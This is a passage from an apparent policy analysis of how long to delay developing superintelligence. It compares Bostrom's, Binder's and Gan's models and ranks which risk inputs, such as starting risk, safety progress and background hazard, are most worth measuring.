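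A planner who can learn which case is true should not commit to either date. The best choice is to cross at once if research turns out to be useless, and to wait 23 years otherwise. Knowing from the start which case is true raises the average chance of a good outcome to 93.4%. Finding out after five years raises it to 93.1%, which keeps about three-quarters of the benefit.

Bostrom similarly compares the best fixed pause with a policy that responds to safety tests, run each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The gain in expected utility looks small, which he attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and detect little. Real tests could also help researchers direct safety work more productively. But they can't improve the date unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

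### Which measurements would help most?

The inputs can be ranked by how much perfect knowledge of each would raise the average chance of a good outcome. This gain is the average chance with the best date for each possible value of the input, minus the average chance with the best single date chosen under uncertainty.

For example, if δ is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.03% or 0.1%, the best single delay is 31 years, which gives an average chance of 98.1%. A planner who knew δ would wait 46, 35 or 23 years respectively, for an average of 98.3%. Knowing δ therefore raises the average chance by about 0.2 percentage points.

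The next table repeats this for each input, holding the others at r = 10%, δ = 0.1% and the p0 in the column heading. In the last column, a rival with a constant 50% risk (q) overtakes at a rate (β) of 20% a year. The values in each row are equally likely.

| Unknown input | Possible values | Points gained by knowing it if p0 is 10% | If p0 is 50% | If p0 is 50% and a rival is close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
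| δ | 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Below 0.1 |
| r | 2%, 5%, 15% | 0.2 | 2.1 | Below 0.1 |
| p0 | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.9 | – | – |
| p0 | 25%, 50%, 75% | – | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| q | 25%, 50%, 75% | – | – | 3.7 |
| β | 1%, 10%, 100% | – | – | 2.5 |

The possible values for each input are judgments, and a wider range makes an input more worth measuring. If p0 is estimated at about 10%, checking that estimate of today's risk is most useful, because a planner who learned that the risk was 1% could avoid decades of unnecessary waiting. More precise estimates of r or δ within these ranges would hardly help.

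Learning whether δ is very high would help much more. If δ could be 0.001%, 0.1% or 1%, as before, knowing the true value is worth 2.6 points, and a study that showed only whether it was 1% would provide 2.4 of them. Research on δ should therefore focus on what could make the next decade unusually dangerous, such as AI already in use, rather than on refining forecasts for the whole century.

If p0 is 50%, measuring r is the first priority, because the best delays for its three values are 118, 65 and 29 years, and no single delay works well for all of them. The value of knowing δ is the same as when p0 is 10%, because raising p0 to 50% adds 16 years to the best delay for every δ.

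A close rival again changes which numbers matter most. The best delay is about four years whether r is 2%, 5% or 15%, and δ is too small to matter. The planner most needs to know which developer is safer. If both have the same unknown risk, the best delay is about four years whether that risk is 25%, 50% or 75%, so learning it barely helps. But if only one of the two risks is unknown, learning it can determine whether the planner should launch at once or let the rival go first. The overtaking rate, β, matters next most. When β is unknown, the best single delay is 14 years, compared with seven if β is known to have its middle value, because a fast rival has probably crossed by then and the remaining years matter only if the rival is slow.

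Gan also gives priority to measuring the productivity of safety research, but for a different reason. His regulator has promised to keep the monthly risk below a limit, whereas Binder's planner can accept more risk when progress is slow. Keeping the promise takes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter. Better evidence also reduces how much value the regulator has to give up to keep it. A regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69% of the fitted value gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years, compared with 4.1% for one who can rule out anything below the fitted value.

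A regulator without better measurements can still choose rules that work under many assumptions. Across Gan's ten versions of how safety research might work, reserving minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a safety pause has a similar range. A monthly limit on risk does better than either in its best case, lowering the probability by 74 points, but in its worst case it raises the probability by 24 points.

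Improving an input can help more than measuring it. If p0 is 10%, knowing r increases the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 percentage points, while raising r from 5% to 10% increases it by almost two.

### When the inputs are linked

These calculations treat the inputs as independent, but a world that does safety work badly may also handle other dangers badly. Suppose p0 is 10%, r is equally likely to be 15% or 5%, and δ is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%, so that the averages match the base case.

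| How the inputs go together | Best delay if r is 15%, in years | Best delay if r is 5%, in years | Best single delay, in years | Points gained by knowing which case is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress with a high hazard | 29 | 21 | 24 | Below 0.1 |
| Slow progress with a low hazard | 14 | 64 | 24 | 1.3 |

The best single delay is the same in both rows. When transition risk is already small, the expected gain from another year of waiting depends almost entirely on r and the expected loss on δ, so the best delay hardly depends on which values occur together. The pairing has a much larger effect on the loss from acting on the wrong numbers. In the first row, slow progress occurs with a high hazard. Slow progress favours a longer wait and a high hazard favours a shorter one, so the two effects largely cancel out. In the second row, slow progress occurs with a low hazard, and both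 favour a longer wait, so the best dates for the two cases are further apart.

The background hazard δ and the rate of safety progress r could plausibly move in opposite directions or in the same direction. If a pause pushed AI work into the military, Bostrom expects more destructive uses of AI and weaker safety research, which would raise δ and lower r. He also suggests that a pause could cause a recession and increase conflict by making people see the world as a fight over limited resources. But AI systems just short of superintelligence could speed up safety research while making bioweapons and swarms of armed drones easier to produce, which would raise both r and δ.

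The starting risk may also be linked to the hazard and the rate of progress. If the world with slow progress and a high hazard also has a p0 of 30%, its best delay is 43 years instead of 21. A planner in a badly run world could therefore have reason to wait longer than one in a well-run world, even though each year of waiting there is nine times as dangerous.
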